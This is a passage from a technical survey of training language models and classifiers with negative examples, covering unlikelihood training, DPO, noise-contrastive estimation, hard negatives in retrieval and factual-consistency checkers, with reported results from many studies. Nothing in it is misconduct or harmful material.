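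Another problem with the comparison is that the original model had never trained on Dialogue NLI, so some of the improvement could have come from the good replies rather than the penalties. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022) provide the missing control in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*. They fine-tuned Blender, a dialogue model with 3 billion parameters, either on good replies alone or on good replies with a penalty on contradictory ones. Each version then produced its ten most likely replies to a yes-or-no question about something it had just said.

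Among lists with at least one consistent reply, the penalty raised the share of consistent replies from 40.6% to 92.0% when the right answer was to confirm, and from 75.9% to 93.8% when it was to deny. So the penalty added something that the good replies didn't. However, the share of lists in which all ten replies were contradictory rose from almost zero to 5.7% for confirmations and 10.0% for denials. The penalized model gave more uniform answers, including when it was wrong.

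Neither experiment shows whether the training carries over to other kinds of contradiction. Li and colleagues tested on new sentence pairs, but these came from the same dataset and contained the same kinds of contradiction. Sato and colleagues also used new sentences, but they built the training and test questions from similar templates, such as asking someone from North Carolina whether they are in South Carolina. Li and colleagues suggest that the loss could also correct errors in causal or common-sense reasoning, given labelled data for those errors, but they didn't check whether training on contradictions had already reduced them.

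I would call this more than a suppressed habit, because the model's preferences depended on what the speaker had said.

 It falls well short of a general notion of error, since every test used the kind of contradiction that the model had trained on.

### What replaces the penalized word

Unlikelihood training penalizes words without specifying what the model should write instead. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, object that it raises the probability of irrelevant words, meaning those that are neither the correct next word nor on the penalized list. In the token-level version, the ordinary loss term also lowers the probability of these words. If the penalty has weight α = 1 and applies to a single word, irrelevant words become more likely overall only when the penalized word's probability is above 0.5.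 But probabilities that high are common in repetition loops, and the sequence-level penalty has no ordinary loss term on the same text to offset the increase.

Unlikelihood training can raise the score of a word it penalizes. Suppose two penalized words have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.20, with α = 1 and a step size of 1. The penalty on the first word raises the second word's score by 0.60. The second word's own penalty and the ordinary loss each lower that score by 0.20, so it increases by 0.20 overall.

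Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 with both of Welleck and colleagues' penalties and had to use a low learning rate. At ten times that rate, the model repeated itself less but often wrote gibberish. One passage about a fish broke down into unrelated fragments and then the word "chin" over and over. Training against one obvious kind of bad text had produced another, which suggests that the model hadn't learned a general sense of what bad text looks like.

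Their alternative, contrastive token learning, compares each penalized word directly with the correct one:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(z_c − z_correct)), summed over the penalized words c

This term raises the correct word's score, lowers those of the penalized words and leaves all others unchanged. With greedy decoding, repeated four-word sequences fell from 50.9% in the original GPT-2 to 0.8%, compared with 14.4% for unlikelihood training at the low learning rate. But perplexity on short passages worsened from 26.0 to 64.0, compared with 27.4 for unlikelihood training. When Jiang and colleagues excluded highly repetitive texts, crowdworkers preferred the contrastive model 48% of the time and the unlikelihood model 43%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

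Lin, Han and Joty (2021) raise a different objection in *Straight to the Gradient*. They point out that when a penalized word has a probability above 1/(α + 1), the gradient on the correct word grows as that word becomes more likely. They argue that training will then lower the correct word's probability, because training is supposed to shrink the gradient.

This argument doesn't work as stated, because gradient descent reduces the loss, not the size of the gradient. The penalty helps the correct word in the case that worried them. For example, with α = 1, a penalized word at probability 0.60 and the correct word at 0.30, an ordinary training step of size 1 raises the correct word's score by 0.70, and adding the penalty increases that to 1.15.

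Their experiments are more useful than the objection. Their own method, ScaleGrad, changes the probabilities used in the ordinary loss instead of adding a separate penalty. It multiplies the probability of every word that hasn't yet appeared in the text by a factor such as 0.2, then rescales all the probabilities before computing the loss. The model then has to raise the probabilities of new words further to fit the same text. In GPT-2, ScaleGrad reduced repeated three-word sequences from 42.4% to 14.3% and raised perplexity from 13.2 to 14.2. Token-level unlikelihood training reduced repetition to 29.1% and raised perplexity to 16.1.

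Lin and colleagues also trained models to write one-paragraph descriptions of images, which is a good test of what the models learned from the penalty. The table shows CIDEr scores with and without a rule that discourages repeated three-word sequences while the model writes.

| Training | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 22.8 |
| Unlikelihood | 14.7 | 22.3 |
| ScaleGrad | 19.4 | 24.6 |

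Unlikelihood training helped only when no separate rule was preventing repetition. If it had taught the model something broader about good descriptions, some of the gain should have remained with the rule in place. The reduction in repetition did carry over to new subject matter, however. After unlikelihood training on Wikipedia, GPT-2's rate of repeated three-word sequences also fell on the Penn Treebank, a different collection of English text, from 42.4% to 25.9%.

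A later refinement supports the idea that likely mistakes make the best negatives for this loss. To stop dialogue models from copying reference text word for word, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) penalized only the most probable word from that text at each step. They report in *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* that this worked better than choosing the word at random or sampling it by probability.

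### Unlikelihood in large models

Two papers explain why the unlikelihood loss is hard to use for long reasoning. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model away from a "negative teacher" that reasons badly. It warns against using plain unlikelihood to do this, because most words in a flawed argument are ordinary ones that a good argument also needs, and because the loss grows without limit as a penalized word's probability p approaches 1. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) traces the loss's instability to the odds p/(1 − p), which also grow without limit.

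A single step of unlikelihood training can change the scores only by a limited amount. With a step size of 1, the penalized token's score falls by p, and all the other scores together rise by p. The problem is that the most probable tokens are pushed down the most, even when they are correct. Suppose training penalizes every token of the baker's near miss. The faulty "47", with a probability of 0.11, is pushed down by 0.11, while a correct and predictable token such as "96", with a probability of perhaps 0.97, is pushed down by 0.97. A plain penalty on log p would instead push "47" down by 0.89 and "96" by 0.03.

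Training on the correct solution at the same time doesn't fully repair this. With α = 1, a token both solutions share has a loss of −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, so the model would become less sure of the steps both solutions get right. To use this loss on a near miss, developers would need to know which token is wrong and penalize only that one.

Negated questions avoid this difficulty, because the whole answer is wrong. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that models often answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. They used several methods to train Gemma 3-12B, an openly released Google model, on questions like this. The table covers new questions from the same dataset, all of which the model could answer correctly without the "not". The last column is the product of the other two and gives the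 share of all questions with an acceptable answer, such as another city.

| Training | Changed its answer | Changed answers of the right type | Changed and of the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 58% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 54% |
| DPO | 100% | 42.8% | 43% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 100% | 97% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 96% |

Unlikelihood training almost eliminated the repeated answer, but the model gave slightly fewer acceptable answers than before training. It had learned to avoid "Madrid" but had not learned to name another city. After DPO, the model gave even fewer acceptable answers.

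The model still learned something broader than a ban on particular words. Its accuracy on the original questions barely changed, from 21.9% to 21.2%, so it could still answer "Madrid" when that was correct. On five other benchmarks, including logic puzzles and questions about images, it changed its answer 89.4% of the time, up from 46.9%. The side effect also appeared on these benchmarks, where only 57.7% of the changed answers were of the right type, down from 96.6%.

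The methods that did better gave the model a target. Supervised fine-tuning supplied replacement answers, but the model then relied on very few of them, and a single answer made up about 92% of its responses in a typical category. Yoon and colleagues propose ALiT, which exaggerates the shift that the word "not" already causes in the model's scores until another answer overtakes the original, then trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. This gives the model a target for every possible first token of the answer, and the model kept most of its original variety.

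## How much can an obviously bad response teach?

Unlikelihood training barely changes a model when the bad text is word salad. DPO sharply lowers the probability of word salad at first, but word salad is easy to separate from a good answer, and once DPO has separated the two responses in a pair, that pair has little further effect on the model.

### The fading update

DPO weights each pair's update by σ(−margin), which shrinks as the margin grows. This weight is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model, using the implicit rewards, assigns to the wrong ranking. The table shows its values for β = 0.1.

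| Widening of the gap since training began | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 |

A pair's weight falls at a rate of σ(margin) × σ(−margin), as Cai and colleagues derive, so it drops fastest at the start, then more slowly, and never reaches zero.

How quickly a pair loses weight in training depends partly on how much the text of its two responses differs. The baker's word salad has ten words. If training makes each of them about seven times less likely, the gap widens by 20, even if the correct solution's probability stays the same. The near miss shares almost all its text with the correct solution, so most of the widening must come from the wrong number and its repeat. To widen the gap by 20, each would have to become about 22,000 times less likely relative to its counterpart in the correct solution.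 The near miss therefore usually keeps a high weight for much longer.

DPO scales the update on the chosen response by the same weight, so once that weight is close to zero for the word salad pair, DPO also stops raising the probability of the correct solution, even if the model could still learn a lot from it.

The weight on ordinary pairs also shrinks if training goes on long enough. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports training GPT-2 Medium for 1,000 passes over 100 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The average gap grew from 11.7 after the first pass to 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. With β at 0.1, a pair with the average gap would have a weight of about 0.014 after 100 passes and 0.00001 after 1,000. Most DPO runs make only a few passes, so in practice the shrinking weight matters mainly for pairs that are easy from the start.

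Separate reward models have the same problem. *APLOT* (2025) analyses the remedy of requiring a minimum score difference μ between the two responses. The update is then proportional to 1 − σ(s − μ), where s is the current difference. For a pair with s = 2, raising μ from 0 to 2 increases this factor from 0.12 to 0.5. A larger μ is useful if the model can still learn from the pair, but with word salad it would mostly prolong the push on text that the model never writes. Mouiche and Bahi argue that pushing on such text brings little benefit and risks squeezing.

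### What the rejected responses contribute

Suppose training had no such limits and could minimize the DPO loss completely, which would multiply the reference model's probabilities by a ratio raised to the power 1/β. To see where that ratio comes from, imagine having to guess which of two responses, a and b, was the chosen one. Let p⁺(y) be how common a response is among the chosen responses to a prompt, and p⁻(y) how common it is among the rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair come from these distributions independently, the odds that a is the chosen one are

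p⁺(a) p⁻(b) / [p⁺(b) p⁻(a)]

The DPO loss is lowest when the model's own odds, *e* raised to the power of the margin, equal these. That happens for every a and b when

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x)]^(1/β)

Pan and colleagues prove this result without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They do need the independence assumption, which fails when developers make the rejected response by editing the chosen one.

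Suppose the chosen solutions to the baker's problem are good but imperfect, with 95% ending in "37" and 5% in "47", and the rejected responses are random words. A random-word generator is equally unlikely to produce either solution, so p⁻ is the same for both and cancels when we compare them. Whatever the model learns about choosing between "37" and "47" therefore comes only from the chosen responses.

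By contrast, a model might usually get this problem wrong, answering "47" 84% of the time and "37" 11% of the time. β is set to 1 here to keep the numbers small. If the rejected responses are the model's own answers, p⁻ equals π_ref and the two cancel, leaving the chosen distribution, as Pan and colleagues point out. The trained model then favours "37" by 19 to 1. If the rejected responses are random words, π_ref stays in the formula, and the trained model favours "37" by only about 2.5 to 1. It keeps some of its original preference for "47" because no rejected response contained that answer.

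With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, and the preference for "37" becomes overwhelming in both cases. So according to the formula, a perfectly trained model could learn a lot from the chosen responses even when the rejected ones are garbage, but real training doesn't get close to this optimum.

If no chosen response ends in "47", the mistake never appears in the data. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO does not directly update the probability of a response that is missing from the pairs. Their theorem assumes that each response can be adjusted separately. In a real network, the shared parameters and the requirement that probabilities add up to one will still change the probability of "47", but nothing in the data steers that change toward making the mistake less likely.

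They also use the formula to explain why degrading the rejected responses changed little in their own benchmark experiments. Two sets of rejected responses can look very different and still produce similar ratios if they differ only where chosen responses are rare. This explains the similar benchmark scores well, but it is less reassuring about subtle mistakes, which occur in those same places.

### Noise that is too easy

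Statisticians faced this problem years before DPO. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) describes how to learn the distribution of some data by training a classifier to tell the data from artificial noise. The ideal classifier depends only on the ratio of the data distribution to the noise distribution. Gutmann and Hyvärinen know the noise distribution because they chose it, so they can multiply the ratio by it to recover the data distribution.

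In theory, almost any noise works, but it must cover the data because the method can't learn about regions that contain no noise samples. If the noise is made only of negative numbers, for example, the method can't learn how positive data are distributed. Gutmann and Hyvärinen also recommend noise that resembles the data, because otherwise the classifier may succeed without learning much about the data's structure.

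In noise-contrastive estimation, the type of noise matters less as the amount of noise grows relative to the data. In the limit, for models whose probabilities already add up to one, any noise gives estimates as accurate as maximum likelihood. But supervised fine-tuning already uses maximum likelihood. If the comparison with DPO holds, even an unlimited number of obviously bad responses would only teach the model what it could have learned from the chosen responses alone.

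Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) show in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* how badly the method can fail with limited data. They used two bell curves centred on the same point, one a million times narrower than the other. The classifier had 10,000 samples from each curve and only one parameter to learn, whose best value was easy to search for, but its estimate was still far from the truth. Exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly.

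They call this the density chasm. In their experiments it appears once the log-likelihoods that the two distributions give to samples of the data differ by more than about 20 nats on average. The baker's correct solution has about 30 tokens and a log-likelihood of −9. A generator that picks each token at random from 10,000 would give it a log-likelihood of about −276, a difference of 267 nats. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) gives a similar example with images, where a classifier can tell photographs from white noise almost perfectly without learning anything meaningful about photographs.

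DPO's fading weight is closely related to a problem in training classifiers. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) plots a classifier's loss for two bell curves in ten dimensions and finds that the loss gets flatter around the best setting as the curves grow more different. When the loss is flat, many settings score almost equally well, so training has little slope to follow towards the best one.

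Rhodes and colleagues propose replacing the easy comparison with a chain of harder ones. They create intermediate datasets between the noise and the data, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results. In the baker's example, the chain might run from word salad to the stray answer, the clumsy attempt, the near miss and the correct solution. But small errors at each link add up. *Classification Diffusion Models* reports that the method still fails on image collections more complicated than handwritten digits.

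The analogy is limited because noise-contrastive estimation usually starts from an untrained model, whereas DPO starts from one that has already learned a great deal about language and arithmetic. An easy contrast provides little training signal to change how such a model already does subtraction.

### Learning the largest difference

An easy pair also gives the model more ways to tell the two responses apart. Cai and colleagues analyse a simplified form of DPO in which training only adjusts the weights on a fixed set of response features. Each update changes these weights in proportion to the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' features. The weights on features that differ most therefore change the most, while the weights on features that both responses share stay the same.

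Suppose there are three features: grammar, relevance to the question and correct arithmetic. The correct solution scores higher than the word salad by 10 units on grammar, 10 on relevance and 1 on arithmetic, because a fluent model probably represents the first two much more strongly. Each feature's weight grows in proportion to its difference, and its contribution to the gap is the weight times the difference, so the contributions are in the ratio 100 to 100 to 1.

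When the gap for the word salad has widened by 20, arithmetic accounts for only 0.1 of that 20. The near miss differs from the correct solution only in arithmetic, so its gap has also widened by only 0.1. The DPO weight for the word salad has by then fallen to 0.12, so further training on that pair will change the model little, even though the model has learned very little about subtraction.

The numbers are invented and real networks also change their features, but the example shows why a low loss can be misleading. Grammar and relevance do make a response better, so the model hasn't learned anything false. The result is worse when the responses differ most in something unrelated to quality, such as a particular model's writing style.

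### Safety training with a giveaway

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in safety training. They fine-tuned six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on general and safety data. They then built seven preference datasets from 10,000 safety-related prompts and ran DPO with β at 0.1. In some datasets, the rejected responses came from a different source than the chosen ones, which made the pairs easy to separate even though none of the rejected responses were garbage.

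To measure safety, the researchers sent each model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful if the answer scored 5. The table gives averages calculated from their results.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average attack success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from an existing dataset | Model's own answer | 57% | 31–69% |
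| Larger open model's answer | Model's own answer | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's answer | Model's own answer | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best answer from six models of similar size | Worst answer from the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
| Human-preferred answer from an existing dataset | Human-rejected answer from that dataset | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best answer from eleven models | Worst answer from the same eleven | 22% | 4–39% |
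| Best of the model's own answers | Worst of the model's own answers | 14% | 1–29% |

A reward model picked the best and worst answers. When Wang and colleagues used the same methods to build datasets from general prompts, the models trained on them scored almost the same on five general benchmarks, so the large differences were specific to safety.

The training curves are consistent with the fading update described above. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. DPO weights each pair's update by 1 − e^(−loss), so a pair with a loss of 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.01. These pairs had therefore nearly stopped contributing to training. When both responses came from the model itself, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high.

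Wang and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses. On the GPT-4o dataset, it scored nearly all chosen responses close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0. On the self-generated dataset, the scores overlapped. They then compared the classifier's loss with attack success across all the models and datasets. Models did badly when the classifier could separate the pairs very easily, best when separating them was moderately hard, and somewhat worse again when it could hardly separate them. They suggest the last group did worse because the two responses may hardly differ in safety, or because some labels may contradict each other.

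This pattern fits the shortcut explanation, but there is another possible one. In the three datasets with the worst results, Wang and colleagues labelled the outside answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected, without comparing the two. All six models had already had safety training, so their own answer to a harmful request may sometimes have been the safer one. Such a pair would train the model to disfavour a good refusal. Among the datasets where a reward model picked both responses, average attack success ranged only from 14% to 28%.

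The advantage of self-generated pairs also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report a cruder score that counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no standard refusal phrase. On this score, attacks succeeded on average 36% of the time when responses were chosen from eleven models, compared with 54% for self-generated pairs.

They did not find the shortcut either. The attack success rate started at 51%. Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses gave 49%, removing formatting marks gave 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores gave 53%. The test had 100 requests, so a change of two points is two requests. The classifier shows that there was a simple way to separate the pairs, but not that the models relied on it.

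### Checkers trained on artificial mistakes

Older research on programs that judge text gives a more direct test, because these programs train on labelled good and bad examples and then have to detect new failures. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced one such program, FactCC, in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. It checks whether a news article supports a sentence from a summary.

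FactCC learned to detect factual errors in summaries from about a million examples made from news articles, half of them wrong. Simple rules created the mistakes by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing "not". FactCC is a version of BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapted for classification. On 503 sentences written by real summarization systems, it reached 74% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. BERT reached only about 52% when trained instead on established datasets for logical inference or fact-checking.

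So artificial mistakes can teach a model to detect real ones. Before writing their rules, Kryściński and colleagues studied the errors that summarization systems made and found that most involved names, numbers and pronouns. They also took their training sentences from the same kind of news article used in the test. Most of the errors that FactCC misjudged were violations of common sense, which are hard to produce with a rule.

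Goyal and Durrett (2021) tested how far this success extends in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They trained several checkers on errors generated by rules, and others on the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, which often contains mistakes. They then evaluated the checkers on real errors in summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and of articles from XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The table shows the range of accuracy across the checkers. Guessing would again score 50%.

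| Training errors | New errors of the same kind | Real CNN/Daily Mail errors | Real XSum errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by rule | 94–96% | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| From a paraphrasing model | 91–98% | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| 2,000 human-labelled XSum examples | – | 56% at best | 66–79% |

A score above 90% on artificial errors was therefore almost useless for predicting performance on XSum. Systems trained on XSum often invent facts, and 60% of the errors Goyal and Durrett found in one system's summaries were of this type. Swapping one name for another from the same article doesn't produce such errors.

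Some rule-made errors can also be detected without reading the source article. In one example from Kryściński and colleagues, a rule changed "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" to "Charlton coach Bordeaux". These corruptions change only a word or two, so keeping an edit small doesn't by itself prevent shortcuts.

Training on real errors didn't solve the problem either. Checkers trained on XSum's human-labelled mistakes did much better on XSum but reached at most 56% on CNN and Daily Mail. How well the training errors matched the test errors mattered more than whether the training errors were real or artificial.

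### Replies from the wrong conversation

Dialogue research has a close equivalent of the baker's stray answer. Programs that score chatbot replies need examples of bad replies, which researchers usually took at random from other conversations. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) asked what such programs learn.

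In one study, people wrote bad replies that reuse words from the conversation. After an exchange about whether someone can do 30 push-ups a minute, one wrote "Push up the window and look out for a minute". Five scoring programs trained on random replies were 73–88% accurate at telling valid replies from random ones, but only 60–69% accurate at telling valid replies from those that reuse words.

Training on more random replies didn't close the gap. The best of the five, a BERT-based scorer called DEB, was first trained on about 650 million valid replies from Reddit and as many random ones. This raised BERT's accuracy on random replies from 73% to 84%, but on tricky replies only from 58% to 60%. Fine-tuning DEB on the new dataset's valid replies, with random replies as negatives, then raised its accuracy on tricky replies to 67%, so the random replies, or the valid ones alongside them, did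 teach it something about harder cases.

Training DEB to reject random replies didn't fully teach it to reject replies with the words out of order. It accepted 88% of valid replies, but it also accepted 69% of them after Sai and colleagues jumbled the words and 60% after they reversed the word order. Random replies are fluent, so DEB could learn to reject them without attending to word order.

Replacing random replies with tricky ones caused the opposite problem. The table compares DEB with RUBER-Large, an older type of scorer.

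| Scorer | Bad replies in training | Accuracy against random replies | Accuracy against tricky replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82% | 69% |
| RUBER-Large | Tricky | 64% | 90% |
| RUBER-Large | Both | 80% | 87% |
| DEB | Random | 88% | 67% |
| DEB | Tricky | 86% | 82% |
| DEB | Both | 89% | 93% |

After training on tricky replies alone, RUBER-Large often accepted replies that had nothing to do with the conversation. It may have learned a different shortcut, since the tricky replies were longer than valid ones on average and were written to repeat words from the conversation, which random replies don't do. Training on both random and tricky replies mostly fixed this, and gave DEB its best results on both tests. Obviously bad replies are still useful because they cover kinds of reply that the harder examples miss, which is a practical case of Gutmann and Hyvärinen's requirement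 that the noise cover the data.

Researchers still use this dataset. *DRE*, a 2025 method for evaluating dialogue, extends the idea to two other datasets by having GPT-4 write the tricky replies.

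## Do near-miss bad responses teach finer distinctions?

DEB, the program for scoring chatbot replies, got much better at rejecting tricky replies once its training included some. Most research on hard negatives, which are bad examples that closely resemble good ones, comes from search, where they clearly teach finer distinctions. But a search model mostly learns the distinctions its negatives contain, and the more a negative resembles a good result, the more likely it is to be a good result that nobody labelled. Hard negatives also help language models, but the gains are smaller and the reasons for them are less clear.

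### Why random passages stop teaching

A retrieval model turns a query and every passage in a collection into embeddings, lists of numbers that act like positions on a map, and returns the passages closest to the query. Developers train it to score a relevant passage above irrelevant ones. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, give the usual loss:

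L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the relevant passage's similarity to the query, each sⱼ is an irrelevant passage's similarity, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction is a softmax, so training lowers each irrelevant passage's similarity in proportion to its softmax probability.

Suppose τ is 0.1, the relevant passage scores 0.8, a closely related but irrelevant passage scores 0.7, and a random passage scores 0.1. The related passage then has a probability of 0.27 and the random one 0.0007, so training pushes the related passage's score down about 400 times as strongly. DPO weights every pair equally at first, but retrieval training compares the scores themselves, so a passage that already scores low has little effect even on the first step.

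The negatives that take the least work to get are the relevant passages for other queries in the same training batch, which are effectively random. To find negatives that are harder to tell from relevant passages, developers can search the collection with BM25, a word-matching formula, and take high-ranking passages that nobody has labelled as relevant. But BM25 only finds passages that share words with the query, so it misses those that are confusing for other reasons. A 2020 method called ANCE instead searches with the model being trained, and repeats the search during training so that the negatives stay difficult as the model improves.

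Wischounig and colleagues report the effect on MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, using MRR@10. Each query scores one divided by the rank of its first relevant result, or zero if none is in the top ten, and MRR@10 is the average of these scores. Random negatives gave 0.261, BM25 negatives 0.299 and ANCE 0.330.

### When the bad example is good

Mining selects unlabelled passages that resemble relevant ones, and many of them are relevant themselves, because annotators read only a small part of a large collection. Wischounig and colleagues report that the developers of RocketQA, a 2021 retrieval system, estimated that 70% of the top-ranked unlabelled passages were relevant. Training on these false negatives penalizes the model for correctly treating them as relevant.

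RocketQA checks each mined passage with a slower, more accurate model and discards those that look relevant. It scored 0.370 on MS MARCO, compared with ANCE's 0.330, although the two systems may differ in other ways. On a collection of COVID-19 research, filtering raised ANCE's score from 0.654 to 0.735. Another method, TriSampler, avoids the hardest candidates and picks negatives that resemble the query but differ from the known relevant passage.

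The 70% figure is for unlabelled passages that a search ranked highly, so it doesn't apply directly to language models, especially where answers can be checked. The closest figure for language models comes from Huang and Goyal, whose reward model preferred the weaker model's answer in roughly 30% of pairs. They hadn't selected those answers for being close in quality, so the rate among near misses could well be higher.

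### Hard negatives against random ones

A good test of hard negatives changes only the negatives. In *HNR-DAC*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on scientific claims. Their system takes a claim and the paper it cites, then uses a reranker, a model that scores each paragraph against the claim, to find the relevant paragraphs. Paragraphs in the same paper share terms and a subject, so many look like evidence without supporting the exact claim.

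The hard negatives were the paragraphs that the reranker scored highest before training, excluding those annotators had marked as evidence. The comparison version used random unmarked paragraphs from the same paper. With five negatives for each correct paragraph, the hard ones raised the share of claims with genuine evidence ranked first by 26.3 percentage points (47 of the 179 test claims). With 15 negatives, the gain was 30.2 points (54 claims).

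These gains are very large, especially since the random paragraphs were already on topic, but they are gains in judging, because the reranker doesn't write anything. They may also depend on the data. The full system got both the verdict and the evidence right for 94.5% of development examples but only 70.2% of hidden test examples. Its score for verdicts alone fell only from 95.8 to 93.1, so most of the decline came from finding the evidence.

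Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, trained retrieval models on the harder task of finding a paper from another field whose idea could solve a given research problem. Each of their 10,573 training examples had nine hard negatives. They had a language model judge whether each candidate negative could help with the problem, and discarded any it judged could. A human annotator agreed with 24 of 25 judgments. The table shows how often the right paper ranked in the top ten of 151 candidates.

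| Retrieval model | Before training | Trained without hard negatives | Trained with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 12% | 32% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 17% | 49% | 69% |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 25% | 44% | 70% |

The models trained without hard negatives still used the other examples in the batch as negatives, and those alone produced a large improvement. Hard negatives then added 18 to 26 points. Some of that gain may come from the test itself, since Jung and colleagues chose its wrong candidates by the same procedure as the hard negatives.

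Hard negatives also raised scores on AnaloBench, where the task is to find a story with the same underlying structure as another story. The 4B model's score rose from 0.376 to 0.468, on a scale from 0 to 1, so what it had learned wasn't limited to research papers. The 8B model's score rose by only 0.014.

Hard negatives from a different source hurt the 8B model. When Jung and colleagues trained it on MS MARCO without hard negatives, its AnaloBench score stayed at about 0.42. With MS MARCO's hard negatives, it fell to 0.26. These negatives were passages that a search had returned but annotators hadn't selected, so some may have been false negatives. Learning to pick out the passage that answers a web query may also have made the model worse at recognizing analogies. The two smaller models scored higher with MS MARCO's hard negatives than without them, but still lower than before training.

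### Changing one side of the pair

A pair can be hard because the bad item looks good or because the good item looks unfamiliar. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, separated these two effects. They wanted embeddings that place a person's opinion near statements the person would agree with, whereas standard embeddings tend to group statements by similar wording. For example, one participant wrote that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. The embedding model placed a copy edited to say "illegal" and "a place" closer to this opinion than a paraphrase that agreed with it.

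Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o write four statements for each of 2,000 opinions. Two agreed with the opinion and two opposed it, and each pair had one statement in nearly the same wording and one in new wording. They trained the same embedding model on different combinations of these statements, with 750 examples per run. The hard test used opposing statements with similar wording and agreeing statements with different wording. The natural test used real votes from 11 online discussion datasets. Guessing would score 50% on both.

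| Agreeing statement | Opposing statement | Hard test | Natural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | Similar wording | 79.9% | 68.5% |
| Similar wording | Similar wording | 78.9% | 66.8% |
| New wording | New wording | 74.1% | 66.0% |
| Similar wording | New wording | 71.1% | 64.3% |
| No training | No training | 48.3% | 65.2% |

On the hard test, the bad example mattered more than the good one. Starting from the easiest pairs, making the opposing statement a near copy added 7.8 points, while rewording the agreeing statement added 3.0. On the natural test, the same changes added 2.5 and 1.7 points, and making both added the sum of the two gains. The hard test is also less independent of the training data than the natural test, because GPT-4o wrote it from the same instructions as the hard training examples.

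The most surprising result was that training on the easiest pairs raised accuracy on the hard test from 48.3% to 71.1%. Wording alone was enough to separate agreement from disagreement in those pairs, so a model could have learned to rely on wording even more. Easy examples supplied most of the improvement, though they slightly lowered accuracy on real votes. Their negatives were fluent statements of the opposite view, not degenerate text. An easy contrast can apparently teach a fine distinction if it contains that distinction, unlike a pair that contrasts correct arithmetic with word salad.

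In the hard pairs, the agreeing statement always has the less familiar wording, so a model trained on them for too long could learn a new shortcut, preferring statements that don't resemble the original. Blair and colleagues stopped after 46 training steps to avoid this. Surface similarity was still the most common problem, and GPT-4o attributed 61% of the 913 remaining errors it classified to it.

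They also measured what false labels cost, by swapping the agreeing and opposing statements in some of the training examples:

| Swapped examples | Hard test | Natural test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 68.6% |
| 10% | 77.1% | 68.5% |
| 30% | 64.1% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 48.6% | 65.6% |

Swapping 30% of the labels removed half of the gain on the hard test but less than a quarter of the gain on real votes, so false labels do the most harm to learning fine distinctions.

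The DPO loss has a similar limit. Suppose the same two answers appear in many pairs and the labels are wrong 10% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model favours the better answer by 9 to 1, a margin of 2.2. With 30% of the labels wrong, the best margin is only 0.85, so the model still favours the better answer, but much less strongly.

### Convincing wrong solutions

One of the best-known results for language models comes from training a model to judge answers rather than write them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to score each step of a mathematics solution. To make good use of their labellers' time, they mostly showed them "convincing" wrong solutions, which the current reward model rated highly but which ended in the wrong answer. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so every label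 was likely to correct a mistake. Checking the final answer also guaranteed that no correct solution was treated as wrong.

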